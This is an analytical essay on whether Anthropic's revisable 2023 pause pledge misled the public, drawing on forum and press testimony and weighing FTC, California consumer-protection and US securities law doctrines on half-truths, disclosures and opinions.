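Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, thought Habryka had chosen a bad example of a real problem. In comments that Mowshowitz collected, Thomas wrote that the quotation was out of context. But he wrote that much of the first version's text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had presented the commitments as "much more ironclad" than they proved to be. He called this poor judgment and counted himself among those at fault. He added that no version of the policy made particularly clear what a "commitment" meant in a document that Anthropic expected to amend.

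The same word led to another dispute when Thomas wrote that the new policy committed Anthropic to publishing certain risk assessments. Habryka asked him to say "intending" instead. Thomas offered "committed to under this policy", which Mowshowitz also rejected. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's post suggested "Anthropic's policy is to", because a public policy means more than an intention and nobody assumes that a policy can't change. Anthropic could have used that wording in 2023, and the only drawback would have been that the pledge sounded less impressive.

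### Karnofsky's earlier writing

Habryka exempted Karnofsky from his complaint, saying that Karnofsky had been clear and consistent throughout. One commenter doubted this and pointed to Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer on if-then commitments. The commenter thought it would be strange if the primer's promise to delay applied only when other developers were delaying too.

Other commenters found the primer consistent with what Karnofsky wrote in 2026. One noted that he had not listed a unilateral pause among the benefits of such commitments. A quotation in the thread showed that he had also suggested "escape clauses" later in the primer, like the one METR proposed in 2023. Habryka replied that this framing was why he had no quarrel with Karnofsky, and that the employees he knew had never spoken in those terms.

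So a reader looking for contradictions took the main promise at face value even though Karnofsky had published the exception in the same document. This is only one reader, but the example shows how someone can miss an exception that appears some distance from the promise.

Another commenter guessed that Karnofsky had wanted companies to promise a pause regardless of their rivals because the promise would push them to work on safeguards, even though he did not think they should pause while others raced ahead. The commenter stressed that this was speculation, and Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it adopted the policy. If anyone who drafted a pledge thought this way, that would be worse than ambiguity, because the plan would depend on other people taking the promise more seriously than the drafters did.

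### Earlier signs of the misreading

Confusion about the pledge was visible from the start. The employee who posted Anthropic's announcement on LessWrong in September 2023 wrote that he was delighted the company had formally committed to its policy. One reader welcomed the commitment to pause training if tests revealed dangerous capabilities and wished other companies would make it too. That year Hubinger defended such policies in a post called *RSPs are pauses done right* and criticized pause campaigners for lacking a coherent proposal. He wrote in 2026 that his argument had always depended on the policies becoming regulation, but someone who saw only the title would have taken them for a kind of pause.

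Well before the 2026 rewrite, another LessWrong commenter wrote that Anthropic's presentation of the policy had misled the AI safety community, because the policy did not strictly require a pause and Anthropic was unlikely to pause. The commenter pointed to the announcement's sentence about being implicitly required to pause, and suspected that many employees also expected more caution from the company than was realistic. The commenter said they would welcome clarifying statements even if Anthropic left the original wording alone. Anyone at Anthropic who read the comment would have known what people were getting wrong and how to correct it.

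Journalists also described the pledge as firm. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* presented the policy as a promise to put stronger safeguards around AI systems as they became more capable. After the rewrite, the descriptions became more absolute. Semafor described a "binary trigger" that would have stopped training unless Anthropic could be certain the AI would be safe. TIME, as Mowshowitz quotes it, reported that the old policy had "categorically barred" the company from training models above a certain level without the right safeguards. Duffy and Eadicicco, in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, contrasted the old policy with a new "nonbinding safety framework" that Anthropic says can and will change, though Anthropic had said much the same of the old policy in 2023.

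Specialists outside the company described the policy in similar terms. In AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, Sarah Myers West, who helps lead a research institute that studies the AI industry, summarized the old policy: if Anthropic believed its tools had outgrown its ability to control them, "they would stop building them". Williams and Freund also wrote that Anthropic had committed to pause, though they noticed the competitor clause.

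Most of these descriptions date from after the change, and a story about a company dropping a promise reads better if the promise was absolute. Reporters also have to simplify. The word "certain" is stronger than anything in the 2023 text. The 2025 article is better evidence of what people believed while the pledge was in force. But the later reports show what a well-informed journalist could understand the policy to mean, and many more people will have read a news story than page 10 of the policy.

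### How much this testimony proves

Karnofsky told his critics he was surprised by how few specifics they gave about who had promised what, and who had made important plans because of it. He guessed there was some truth in their claims, but he had mostly seen just the Hubinger quotation, and had been at Anthropic full-time for only about a year. The critics' case is stronger now that Thomas has made his admission and Bloom has described his own conversations. One reader commented on Mowshowitz's post that the change had taught them their trust was misplaced, and that they no longer took Anthropic's corporate statements at face value.

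This evidence varies in quality. Anyone can check the 2023 exchange word for word, though people disagree about its meaning. Habryka's conversations bear more directly on what employees told outsiders, but he is a longtime critic recalling private remarks, mostly without names or dates. Karnofsky and Thomas deserve particular weight because they were admitting fault on their own side. A commenter noted that Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, stood to gain a fortune when the company went public, which gave him a strong reason to play the problem down.

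In the comments on Mowshowitz's post, readers debated how far to trust such recollections. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI companies, had written that he never believed in the policy and that people should now see he was right to call it empty. One reader searched for a written prediction from before the change and found none. Habryka remembered Yudkowsky making such predictions at a 2024 event, in front of at least thirty people, and thought that asking two or three of them would give good evidence. The reader worried about hearsay, selective reporting and hindsight bias, the tendency to remember an outcome as more predictable than it was, and expected ten witnesses to give ten slightly different versions. But the reader was happy to accept Yudkowsky's word about his own past beliefs.

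People who say they took the policy for a firm promise are the best witnesses to what they believed. When they say that an employee led them to believe it, they are also reporting someone else's words, and a date, a second witness or a written record would make the account much stronger. Hindsight can distort memories, since people who trusted Anthropic may now remember a firmer promise and people who doubted it may remember firmer doubts. Comments written before February 2026 are therefore better evidence than recollections written afterward.

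Anthropic's later conduct doesn't show how people read its policy in 2023. Mowshowitz promised in April to admit he was wrong about the company if it ever paused for an extended period at real cost. On November 30, Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. But a company can pause without having been bound to do so.

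Despite these weaknesses, the evidence is enough to show that readers did misread the pledge and that some of Anthropic's own employees contributed to the misreading. It also shows that the company could have known, since its employees took part in the conversations and posted on a forum where critics described the problem. According to Thomas, staff could widely see early discussion of something like the new approach by January 2025, more than a year before Anthropic published it. This does not prove that the decision-makers knew outsiders were relying on the old promise, and Mowshowitz confirmed that the board approved the change only very recently.

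Some evidence also suggests that the impression was useful to the company. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works on AI policy, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics and to recruit people who cared about safety. Thomas thought some critics had probably been dismissed this way. He agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment, but thought talk of not pushing the frontier had mattered more. He would not comment on whether the commitments had helped the company raise money.

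The testimony cannot show how common the misreading was, because people who had understood the revision clause and felt no grievance had little reason to post. Even some experts did not share the misreading. Several of the most vocal critics, including Habryka and Yudkowsky, had expected Anthropic to back down. The testimony also cannot separate the effect of the published policy from that of employees' informal remarks, for which the company may or may not be legally responsible. Someone choosing between chatbots would probably never have heard those remarks, and might have known of the policy only from a headline, if at all.

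## Consumer-protection law: net impression and omission

Under consumer-protection law, a customer who saw a headline about a pledge matters more than a specialist who argued about it on LessWrong. The federal rule comes from Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" without defining deception. The FTC (1983) explained its interpretation in its Policy Statement on Deception, a letter to a congressional committee that the agency still relies on.

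Two commissioners dissented because the letter narrowed the law. Rosch (2007), a later commissioner, described the older approach in a speech to California lawyers, *Deceptive and Unfair Acts and Practices Principles*. He said the FTC could act against anything with a tendency to deceive, even if it would fool only "the ignorant, the unthinking and the credulous". Since 1983 the FTC has looked for practices likely to mislead people who are acting reasonably, on a subject that matters to their choices.

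### The elements of deception

The FTC first identifies a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead. It does not have to show that anyone was misled or, as it noted in *In the Matter of International Harvester Company* (1984), that the company meant to mislead. A developer could therefore publish the sample pledge in good faith and still deceive its customers.

The FTC judges a statement by its net impression, reading the document as a whole. The wording of an express claim establishes its meaning, but the FTC sometimes needs outside evidence, such as a survey, to establish an implied claim. The sample pledge opens with the express claim that the developer will not train a more capable model until certain safeguards are in place. It may also imply that the developer will not lift this restriction when it becomes inconvenient. The complaint about revisability depends on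 whether reasonable readers would infer this second claim.

A pledge can also imply that the developer plans to keep it. The FTC treats an advertised offer as deceptive if the seller does not genuinely intend to sell the product, as in bait-and-switch sales. By the same reasoning, a developer that published a pledge while planning to drop it would be misrepresenting its plans. The FTC would not need to prove that the developer wanted to deceive anyone, but it would need evidence of the plan to drop the pledge, because that plan makes the pledge false.

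Consumers must also be acting reasonably. The FTC's example of an unreasonable reading is the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But a reading can be reasonable even if most people do not share it, and misleading "a significant minority" of reasonable consumers is enough for deception. If a statement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one.

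When a company addresses a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would respond. It would judge an advertisement to doctors by what doctors know, and an advertisement selling a supposed cure to dying patients by how those patients are likely to read it. If only safety researchers saw the sample pledge, the FTC would assume a reader who knows that safety frameworks have versions and changelogs. If the developer put the pledge's opening sentence on the page where it sells subscriptions, the FTC would assume an ordinary customer who doesn't know this.

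Finally, the claim or omission must be material, or likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, because companies seldom promote things that customers don't care about. It also presumes that information is material if the seller knew, or should have known, that an ordinary consumer would need it to evaluate the product. The company may rebut either presumption with evidence. The FTC is more cautious about implied claims, and may look for a higher price, a reliable survey or credible testimony. The sample pledge's opening promise is express, so the presumption covers it, but the impression that the promise is permanent is only implied.

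### When silence deceives

The FTC used the *International Harvester* case to explain which silences are deceptive. The company made gasoline tractors with the fuel tank in front of the driver, above and behind the engine. Heat could build up pressure in the tank, and if the driver opened the cap, fuel could shoot out and catch fire. Of the roughly 1.3 million tractors the company made after 1939, twelve injured someone this way, and at least one person died.

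International Harvester had known about the pattern since 1955. From 1963 its manuals warned drivers not to open the cap while the engine was running or hot, but they did not mention the danger of a fuel geyser. Owners of older tractors did not receive the new manuals. The company gave a full warning only in 1980, when it wrote to about 630,000 customers.

The FTC explained that a company can deceive by telling a half-truth. The makers of Geritol, a tonic, advertised that it could relieve tiredness without disclosing that most tiredness has causes the tonic doesn't treat. A company can also deceive without making any claim, if the circumstances of a sale imply something false. Someone who sells a used product that looks new, or an abridged book, without saying so misleads the buyer. Merely offering a product for sale implies that it is reasonably fit for its purpose.

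In a pure omission, the seller says nothing on the subject and nothing about the sale gives the silence a meaning. The FTC does not treat this as deceptive, even if customers hold a false belief that the seller could have corrected. It gave the example of a shopper who wants to know a canning company's policy on trade with Chile. A seller cannot guess every such concern, and an advertisement that addressed them all would be unreadable. The silence also may not be deliberate, so the FTC cannot assume that requiring the company to disclose the information would do more good than harm.

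The judge who first heard the tractor case found deception, reasoning that selling a tractor implies that it is fit to use. The FTC disagreed. It reasoned that an accident rate below 0.001 percent over more than 40 years did not make the tractors unfit, so the company's silence had not implied anything false.

The FTC instead found the silence unfair, which required it to weigh costs and benefits. The injuries were severe, and the final warning program had cost about $2.8 million, which the FTC considered small compared with the injuries a warning could have prevented. Drivers could have avoided the accidents by leaving the cap alone, but they could not reasonably be expected to do so without knowing why it mattered. The FTC issued no order, since the company had stopped making gasoline tractors and had already warned their owners.

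A developer that had never said when it would stop training would be in much the same position as the canning company. In the sample pledge, however, the developer chose to address that subject, so a critic would call the opening sentence a half-truth.

Unfairness would be harder to prove than deception. The developer could easily have added a sentence to the first page, but the FTC would still need to show a substantial injury that customers could not reasonably have avoided. A subscriber who would have chosen another chatbot has lost, at most, the price of the subscription. The FTC can add up small losses across many people, but it does not ordinarily count distress as an injury. The developer would also point out that anyone could have read the governance section.

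### When a qualifying disclosure works

The developer did disclose its power to revise the sample pledge, but about twenty pages after the promise. The FTC would consider whether that disclosure reached the people who saw the promise. The FTC staff's guidance on online advertising, *.com Disclosures* (2013), advises companies to build a limitation into the claim itself where they can. Otherwise, they should place the disclosure as close to the claim as possible, make it easy to notice and write it in plain language. They should not leave a necessary disclosure to the terms of use.

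In a later post, the FTC told businesses, "What the headline giveth, the footnote cannot taketh away." The test is whether consumers notice the disclosure, read it and understand it, so the FTC did not prescribe a type size or position. The FTC repeated much of this in a proposed statement on AI in July 2026, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FTC Frames AI Output Steering as a Potential Section 5 Risk* (2026).

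The sample pledge is worded fairly plainly. Anyone can understand "We may revise this policy", though the sentence doesn't make clear that a revision could remove the promise on the first page. The sentence could also be more prominent, since it is one ordinary sentence among many. Its main weakness is its distance from the promise. A link beside the opening sentence would help if its label described what it led to, such as "How we can change this commitment" rather than "Governance".

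Fine print is sometimes enough to qualify a headline. In an advertisement by the manufacturer Litton, the FTC accepted it for a detail of limited relevance but rejected it for a fact that undercut the headline. In another case, people had to read the text of an advertisement to enter a contest, so the text corrected any false impression from the headline. A developer could argue that people who want to know exactly what it has promised must likewise read the policy. But a customer can form an impression from the opening sentence without ever having to read the rest.

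Better placement of a disclosure is not always enough, because the FTC staff also advise that a disclosure may limit a claim but not contradict it, and that a company must change the claim if it does. Whether the revision clause contradicts the sample pledge depends on which changes it allows. A clause that only lets the developer improve its tests and safeguards limits the promise. But if the developer may delete the promise at any time and for any reason, the two sentences together come close to "We will not do this unless we decide to." Even then, the developer must still amend the text before it acts, so part of the promise remains. The developer could avoid the problem by opening with "Our current policy is not to train a more capable model until these safeguards are in place, and we will publish any change before acting on it."

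This guidance does not have the force of law, and the staff wrote it for advertisements. People expect a long policy to cover different subjects in different sections, so a court might allow more distance there than in an advertisement. The developer would have less excuse if it quoted the opening sentence alone in a blog post or on a sales page.

### Whether the sample pledge is a half-truth

A critic could begin with the word "until" in the opening sentence. If the restriction lasts until the safeguards are in place, readers would naturally infer that nothing else will end it. But the developer can also end it by amending the policy. It would be most tempted to do this when the safeguards were proving slow or expensive, which is also when a customer who cares about safety would most want the promise to hold.

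On this view, the developer told readers about the demanding way out of the pledge and disclosed the easy one only on a page that few of them would reach. Every sentence in the document is true, but the FTC can still find deception if true statements create a false expectation that further disclosure would have prevented. The developer knew about the clause when it wrote the opening sentence and could have mentioned it there in a few words.

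The developer can reply that its readers were not mistaken. People know that company policies can change, as bank fees and airline baggage rules do. The revision clause only confirms this, so it need not be prominent. The developer also published the clause in the same document, where journalists and rivals could find it and point it out. When the FTC assesses what consumers are likely to understand, it considers whether they can get the missing information elsewhere and how familiar they are with the product. The promise was also accurate, because the developer would not train the model while the promise was in force, and customers could check whether it still was.

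The reply is persuasive about ordinary updates but less so about removing the central promise, because people who know that policies change may still expect a company to keep a promise that begins with "We will not". The LessWrong critics drew the same distinction about Anthropic's promise to pause. They are a small and unusual group, but the FTC can find a practice deceptive without showing that it would mislead most consumers.

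Much would also depend on how the developer presented the document. If it called the pledge a commitment and used it to set itself apart from its rivals, it would have trouble arguing that everybody understood the pledge as a policy that could change. That argument would be much stronger if the developer had called it a policy throughout and put a version number and date beside the promise.

### Whether consumer law covers a safety pledge

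A developer may also object that consumer law does not apply to such statements. A lawsuit against Nike provides some of the best answers. In 1996 and 1997, news reports alleged that workers in factories making Nike's products were underpaid and abused. Nike responded with press releases and letters to newspapers and universities. Marc Kasky, a California resident, sued on behalf of the public, alleging that Nike's responses contained false statements. A trial court dismissed the case because it considered the statements part of a public debate and therefore fully protected by the Constitution, and an appeals court agreed.

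In *Kasky v. Nike, Inc.* (2002), the California Supreme Court voted four to three to let a suit over Nike's statements go ahead. The constitution does not protect false or misleading commercial speech, and the majority held that a statement's speaker, intended audience and content determine whether it is commercial. Nike sold shoes, was allegedly trying to reach people who bought them, and was describing its own operations. The court did not decide whether any of Nike's statements were false.

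The objection that customers never read safety frameworks is a good one when a statement reaches only lawmakers, researchers and employees. But companies often address several audiences at once. The California Supreme Court counted reporters and reviewers as part of a commercial audience if they are likely to repeat the message to buyers. It added that an advertisement aimed mainly at customers remains commercial even if the company also hopes to influence investors or lawmakers.

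A promise to develop AI carefully could matter to some customers, contrary to the further objection that nobody chooses a chatbot because of a promise about future models. The FTC requires only that a claim is likely to affect customers' choices, not that their preferences are sensible. Similarly, the California court thought that labor practices mattered to many shoppers, and gave the example of an advertisement for cherries picked by union workers.

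The FTC's presumption that safety claims are material usually concerns products that could hurt their users, such as faulty tires. It may not apply to the sample pledge, which is about a model that does not exist yet and may endanger people who are not customers. The critic must also show that the power to revise the pledge would matter to buyers. This is harder than showing that the promise would matter, because a customer might like the promise and not mind the revision clause. A survey could test this, as could evidence that the developer charged more because of its reputation for caution.

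The FTC is also reluctant to bring cases over cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge for themselves, since a seller who disappoints customers will lose them. A chatbot subscription is fairly cheap and renews every month, but customers cannot tell from using it whether its maker would keep a promise to stop training.

The last objection is that a safety pledge is an opinion on public policy. The California court distinguished what Nike said about its factories from any views it expressed on globalization, which remained fully protected. A developer is likewise free to argue that a pause by one company would leave the field to careless rivals, but "We will not train a more capable model" is a statement about its own operations.

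The court's reasoning in *Kasky* applies less clearly to a promise than to a description of factory wages. The court stressed that Nike could easily check the facts about its own business, but nobody can check what a company will do in three years. However, a developer publishing a pledge already knows who can revise it and on what conditions. A complaint that the developer concealed the power to revise the pledge is therefore easier to bring under *Kasky* than a complaint that it later changed its mind.

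The FTC generally does not pursue honest opinions or obvious puffery, and "We care deeply about safety" probably qualifies. The sample pledge is much more specific. The FTC can also act on an opinion if the company does not honestly hold it or if reasonable people take it as a statement of fact.

The developer's best argument may be about purpose, because commercial speech under *Kasky* promotes sales. The developer could say that it wrote its framework to guide its staff and show lawmakers what regulation might look like, as Karnofsky said he had hoped such policies would do. The court held that a secondary political purpose does not protect an advertisement. It did not decide how to treat a statement whose main purpose is political and whose effect on sales, if any, is incidental.

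*Kasky* is also not settled law nationwide. The dissenting judges thought it unfair to hold Nike liable for factual errors that its critics could make freely. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding it (*Nike v. Kasky and the Definition of Commercial Speech*). The California test also departed from the established federal ones, according to *Commercial Speech and the First Amendment in the 21st Century* (2008). The FTC (2016) has its own list of factors, taken from a 1988 case against the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds.

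### California's standard

California's main consumer laws prohibit statements that are "likely to deceive" the public, including true statements that mislead. This resembles the federal rule because California courts largely followed the FTC after 1983, as Rosch explained. But several differences make a case harder to win in California. In *Whiteside v. Kimberly Clark Corp* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court applying California law, described the standard as a probability that "a significant portion" of consumers could be misled. For the FTC, it is enough that a significant minority could be misled, and the agency has said it will not require proof of any threshold number.

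California's false advertising law also applies only if the company knew, or should have known with reasonable care, that its statement was untrue or misleading. The FTC does not have to prove this. Rosch found that courts applying California law had also been demanding about evidence. One court found declarations from a few consumers and a professor of rhetoric insufficient, and another rejected a claim that rested on testimony from two of the 300 people who had received a message. Under that approach, testimony from a handful of disappointed readers would not prove that the sample pledge was misleading.

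California is more favorable to a critic in other ways. Consumers can sue there themselves, and courts rarely dismiss such cases at the outset because what consumers understand is usually a question of fact. California courts also have a well-developed rule about fine print. In *Whiteside*, a customer complained that baby wipes labeled "plant-based" contained synthetic ingredients. Some packs had an asterisk leading to the words "70%+ by weight" elsewhere on the front, while others disclosed the synthetic ingredients only on the back. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the claims about packs with the asterisk but let the others proceed.

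The court explained that a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case should not consider the back of a package if the front could plausibly mislead a reasonable customer. The judge may consider the back only if the front is so unclear that customers would need more information to know what it promised. In an earlier case, the words "Nature Fusion" on a shampoo bottle were that vague. The opening of the sample pledge is far more definite, so a judge who treated it like the front of a package might not consider the revision clause before trial. The asterisk ruling suggests that a short note on the same page would greatly help the developer.

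The developer's argument that everyone knows policies change also has a parallel in California. In another case the Ninth Circuit discussed, a shopper complained that "100% New Zealand Manuka Honey" was only about 60 percent from manuka flowers. The court had rejected the claim, partly because reasonable buyers know bees visit more than one kind of flower. It also expected buyers of specialty honey to take more care than a parent hurrying through a grocery store. Readers of a long safety framework may resemble the honey buyers. But a company can make a promise that is hard to revoke, for example by signing a contract, whereas nobody can make honey from only one kind of flower.

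### Kelley Drye on voluntary commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Commentators complained that nobody could enforce them. The law firm Kelley Drye disagreed in a blog post, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* (2023), arguing that the FTC can act when a company breaks a public promise to consumers, whether the promise appears in a privacy policy or a blog post. The companies had affirmed their commitments in public, and some had repeated them on their own websites.

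The firm pointed to the many companies that the FTC had pursued for falsely claiming to comply with voluntary programs on transferring Europeans' personal data to the United States. It also argued that vague wording would not necessarily protect a developer, because the FTC considers how an ordinary consumer would understand the wording, which may differ from a contracts lawyer's reading. In *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, also saw a risk of FTC action, but noted that the commitments included no enforcement terms and that those about particular models covered only models more powerful than any then available.

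Kelley Drye acknowledged that words like "developing" and "prioritizing" gave the companies leeway, and that most of the FTC's privacy cases had ended in settlements. A settlement shows what the FTC was willing to allege and the company to accept, but no court has tested the theory.

Kelley Drye's analysis is also limited to companies that break their promises, which matters more for revisability. A company that falsely claims to follow a data program misstates its current practice. A developer that properly amends its pledge before training the next model has broken no promise, so the FTC would need the half-truth theory to act against it.

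The FTC's record on AI offers little direct guidance on this. Sayyed (2026), in a comment on the FTC's proposed statement, agreed that AI products are not exempt from Section 5 and cited four recent cases, all about how well a product worked. Anyone can test such a claim against the product, but to challenge the sample pledge, the FTC would have to establish what people believed about a promise the developer may never have broken.

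## Securities law: half-truths, opinions and promises

Under securities law, an investor who feels deceived by a safety pledge must show that it gave a false picture of something that affects the shares' value. A promise to stop training could raise or lower that value, so an investor and a worried customer may want different things from the same promise.

### Two ways for investors to sue

Rule 10b-5(b), the main antifraud rule, prohibits a company from making an untrue statement of a material fact, or from leaving out a material fact if the omission makes its other statements misleading. The statement can appear anywhere, including in a blog post or an interview, as long as it is connected with trading in securities. An investor who sues must prove intent to deceive or, in most courts, extreme recklessness. The complaint must describe facts that make such intent or recklessness at least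 as plausible as an innocent explanation. The investor must also show that they relied on the statement and lost money because of the deception.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers far fewer statements but requires the investor to prove much less. It applies only to the registration statement, as it stood on the day it took effect. The investor does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Good faith is not a defense for the company, but it can reduce the damages by proving that its shares fell for some other reason.

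Anthropic (2026) announced on November 18 that its registration statement had taken effect, which exposed it to Section 11, and that it had priced 980 million shares at $83 each. Buyers in that offering would find it hard to sue under Section 11 over the original promise to pause, because Anthropic had publicly withdrawn it nine months earlier. People who bought or sold Anthropic's private shares while the promise stood would have to sue under Rule 10b-5 instead.

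OpenAI is still private. It filed confidentially for an initial public offering in June (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO as it positions itself for AI arms race*), and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company would not rush (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the offering has moved to the first half of 2027 and that OpenAI is seeking up to $20 billion at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion. A draft registration statement creates no liability under Section 11 until it takes effect, but Rule 10b-5 already covers what OpenAI tells prospective investors in its current fundraising.

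Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind), Meta and Microsoft have traded publicly for years. AI models are only part of their business, so their shareholders may find it harder to show that a safety pledge affected the share price.

### Half-truths and pure omissions

The leading case on silence involves Macquarie Infrastructure, which owned a company that stored bulk liquids, including a heavy fuel oil with a sulfur content of nearly 3 percent. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a rule that would limit the sulfur in ships' fuel to 0.5 percent by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for the heavy oil was declining, and Macquarie's shares fell about 41 percent.

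In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that pure omissions do not violate Rule 10b-5(b), even when another regulation requires the company to speak. SEC regulations require companies to describe known trends that are reasonably likely to affect their revenue. Moab, an investor, argued that Macquarie had breached this duty, and an appeals court agreed that a breach was enough to support a claim under the rule. Under the Supreme Court's decision, the investor must also identify something the company did say and show that the omission made it misleading.

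A child who ate a whole cake makes a pure omission if he doesn't tell his parents, and tells a half-truth if he says he "had dessert", in the Court's example. The Court also borrowed an example from contract law, in which a land seller reveals that two new roads may run near the property but not that a third might cut through it.

The opening sentence of the sample pledge resembles the land sale because it mentions the safeguards but not the revision clause. But the seller never revealed the third road, while the developer disclosed the clause twenty pages later.

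Moab also argued that investors know companies must report bad trends, so they take silence to mean there are none. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because it would make the words "statements made" in the rule meaningless. An investor in a developer known for its caution could similarly argue that its silence about revision was reassuring. After *Macquarie*, though, the investor would need to point to a particular sentence and explain what it led people to believe about revision.

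The Court expressly declined to decide what counts as a statement, when a statement is misleading as a half-truth, or whether two neighboring parts of Rule 10b-5, which prohibit fraudulent schemes and practices, cover pure omissions. The appeals court had also said that a company that speaks on a topic must tell "the whole truth" about it, and the Supreme Court did not review that principle. Taken literally, the principle would require a developer that mentions a pause to explain who can cancel it. But the Supreme Court repeated that Rule 10b-5 creates no general duty to disclose everything material, which favors a narrower reading. On that reading, the developer must mention its power to revise the pledge only if what it said would otherwise give a false impression of whether the pledge can be revised.

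Section 11 is broader because it also covers the omission of facts that the regulations require in a registration statement. Suppose a developer going public expects its own pledge to force a long pause and doesn't tell investors. The pause would be a known uncertainty with an obvious effect on revenue, so buyers could sue without finding a half-truth. Unlike the complaints on LessWrong, theirs would be that the pledge was firmer than they had realized.

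### Three ways an opinion can mislead

Developers often phrase their pledges as beliefs and intentions, so the law on opinions matters here. Omnicare supplied pharmacy services to nursing homes and accepted rebates from drug manufacturers. In the registration statement for a public offering, it wrote that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued the company over alleged kickbacks. Pension funds that had bought the shares then sued under Section 11, citing a warning from one of Omnicare's own lawyers that a particular contract carried "a heightened risk" of liability.

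The U.S. Supreme Court held that an honest opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. A chief executive who says "I believe our TVs have the highest resolution on the market", unaware that a rival launched a sharper one last month, is mistaken but has honestly stated a belief. Without the words "I believe", the statement would be false even if the mistake were innocent.

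An opinion can mislead if the speaker does not hold it. An executive who says "I believe our televisions are the best on the market" while knowing that they are second best has made a false statement about that belief. An opinion can also contain a false statement of fact, as when the executive adds that the televisions are the best because of a patented technology that the company does not use.

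A sincere opinion can also mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis. A company that writes "We believe our conduct is lawful" leads investors to expect that it made some meaningful legal inquiry. If it never consulted a lawyer, or its lawyers advised the opposite, the sentence may mislead even though the company believes it. But the Court said the company need not disclose one junior attorney's doubts if six senior colleagues approved, even if the junior attorney later proves right. Investors know that people weigh conflicting facts when they form opinions.

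Context can correct an opinion that would mislead on its own. The reasonable investor reads each sentence of a registration statement together with the text around it, "including hedges, disclaimers, and apparently conflicting information", and considers the customs of the industry. Omnicare had put caveats next to both of its opinions, warning that others might interpret the laws differently and that the government had expressed significant concerns about some rebates. The Court did not decide whether these caveats were enough, and sent the case back to the lower courts.

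The law firm Goodwin (2015) emphasized that the ruling sets a demanding standard for investors, who must identify particular facts about what the company knew or what inquiry it made. The Court called this "no small task". A company can protect itself by giving the basis for its opinion or making clear how tentative the opinion is. Another firm, Choate, thought this advice understated how hard it is to disclose the basis for an opinion that weighs good and bad factors against each other. *Omnicare* was a Section 11 case, but federal appeals courts in New York and California have since applied its reasoning to Rule 10b-5.

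### "We are committed to pausing"

Suppose a developer announces, "We are committed to pausing if safeguards lag." This is a promise about the future, so it isn't true or false in the way a factual sentence about televisions is. But like an opinion, it conveys the speaker's present state of mind, in this case that the developer intends to pause.

The Supreme Court has treated a secret intention to break a promise as securities fraud. In *Wharf v. United International Holdings* (2001), a company sold an option to buy shares in a Hong Kong cable business while privately intending never to honor it, which made the option worthless to the buyer. The Court held that this violated the law behind Rule 10b-5.

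The case is similar if the developer's management has already decided to drop its pledge before it can cause a pause. The case is less clear if management only expects to drop the pledge. Executives might sincerely say that they would pause tomorrow if the safeguards fell behind tomorrow, while expecting to amend the policy long before the safeguards fall behind. They would not be lying about what they would do under the current policy.

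They might still mislead investors about the basis of the commitment. A reasonable investor would probably expect a company that announces such a commitment to have considered what a pause would cost and found that it could afford one. If an internal analysis had concluded that a pause would last years and that the company could not survive it, the company would be like one that calls its conduct lawful against its lawyers' advice. A draft policy without the pledge, already circulating among the people who would approve it, would be similar evidence.

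The example of the junior attorney helps the developer. In a large company, someone will usually think its pledges are unwise, so Anthropic's commitment could have been sincere even though Holden Karnofsky spent a year pushing for a change. To prove that the commitment was misleading at a particular time, an investor would need to know what the decision-makers thought then and how seriously they had taken Karnofsky's view.

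The pledge could also contain a false statement of fact. If the developer wrote "We are committed to pausing, and have set aside the money to do so", an investor could check whether the money was there. "Our board cannot waive this requirement" would be false if the board could waive it. Factual claims like these make a pledge more persuasive and much easier to challenge.

A developer may intend to keep its pledge but have the power to drop it. If it has no hidden plan or damaging analysis to disclose, an investor can complain only that the developer did not mention that power. The complaint is weak if the developer published a revision clause. It is fairly weak even without one, because investors consider the customs of the industry, and safety frameworks routinely provide for updates. The complaint would be stronger if the developer had used words such as "irrevocable" or had denied that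 it could drop the pledge.

The clause "We may revise this policy" discloses management's power to revise the pledge, which is all investors need to know if management means to keep it. The clause does not disclose that management expects to use that power soon. A developer that expects to do so could follow the Court's advice in *Omnicare* and disclose how tentative its commitment has become.

The placement of the clause matters less here than under California's rule about packaging, because the court in *Omnicare* presumed that investors read the whole registration statement. That presumption fits a formal filing better than a blog post, so a developer that repeats its promise in an interview without the clause has less protection. But once a company's shares trade in an active market, it can also argue that investors collectively knew about the clause because it was public, and that the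 share price already reflected it. This argument does not cover management's private expectations.

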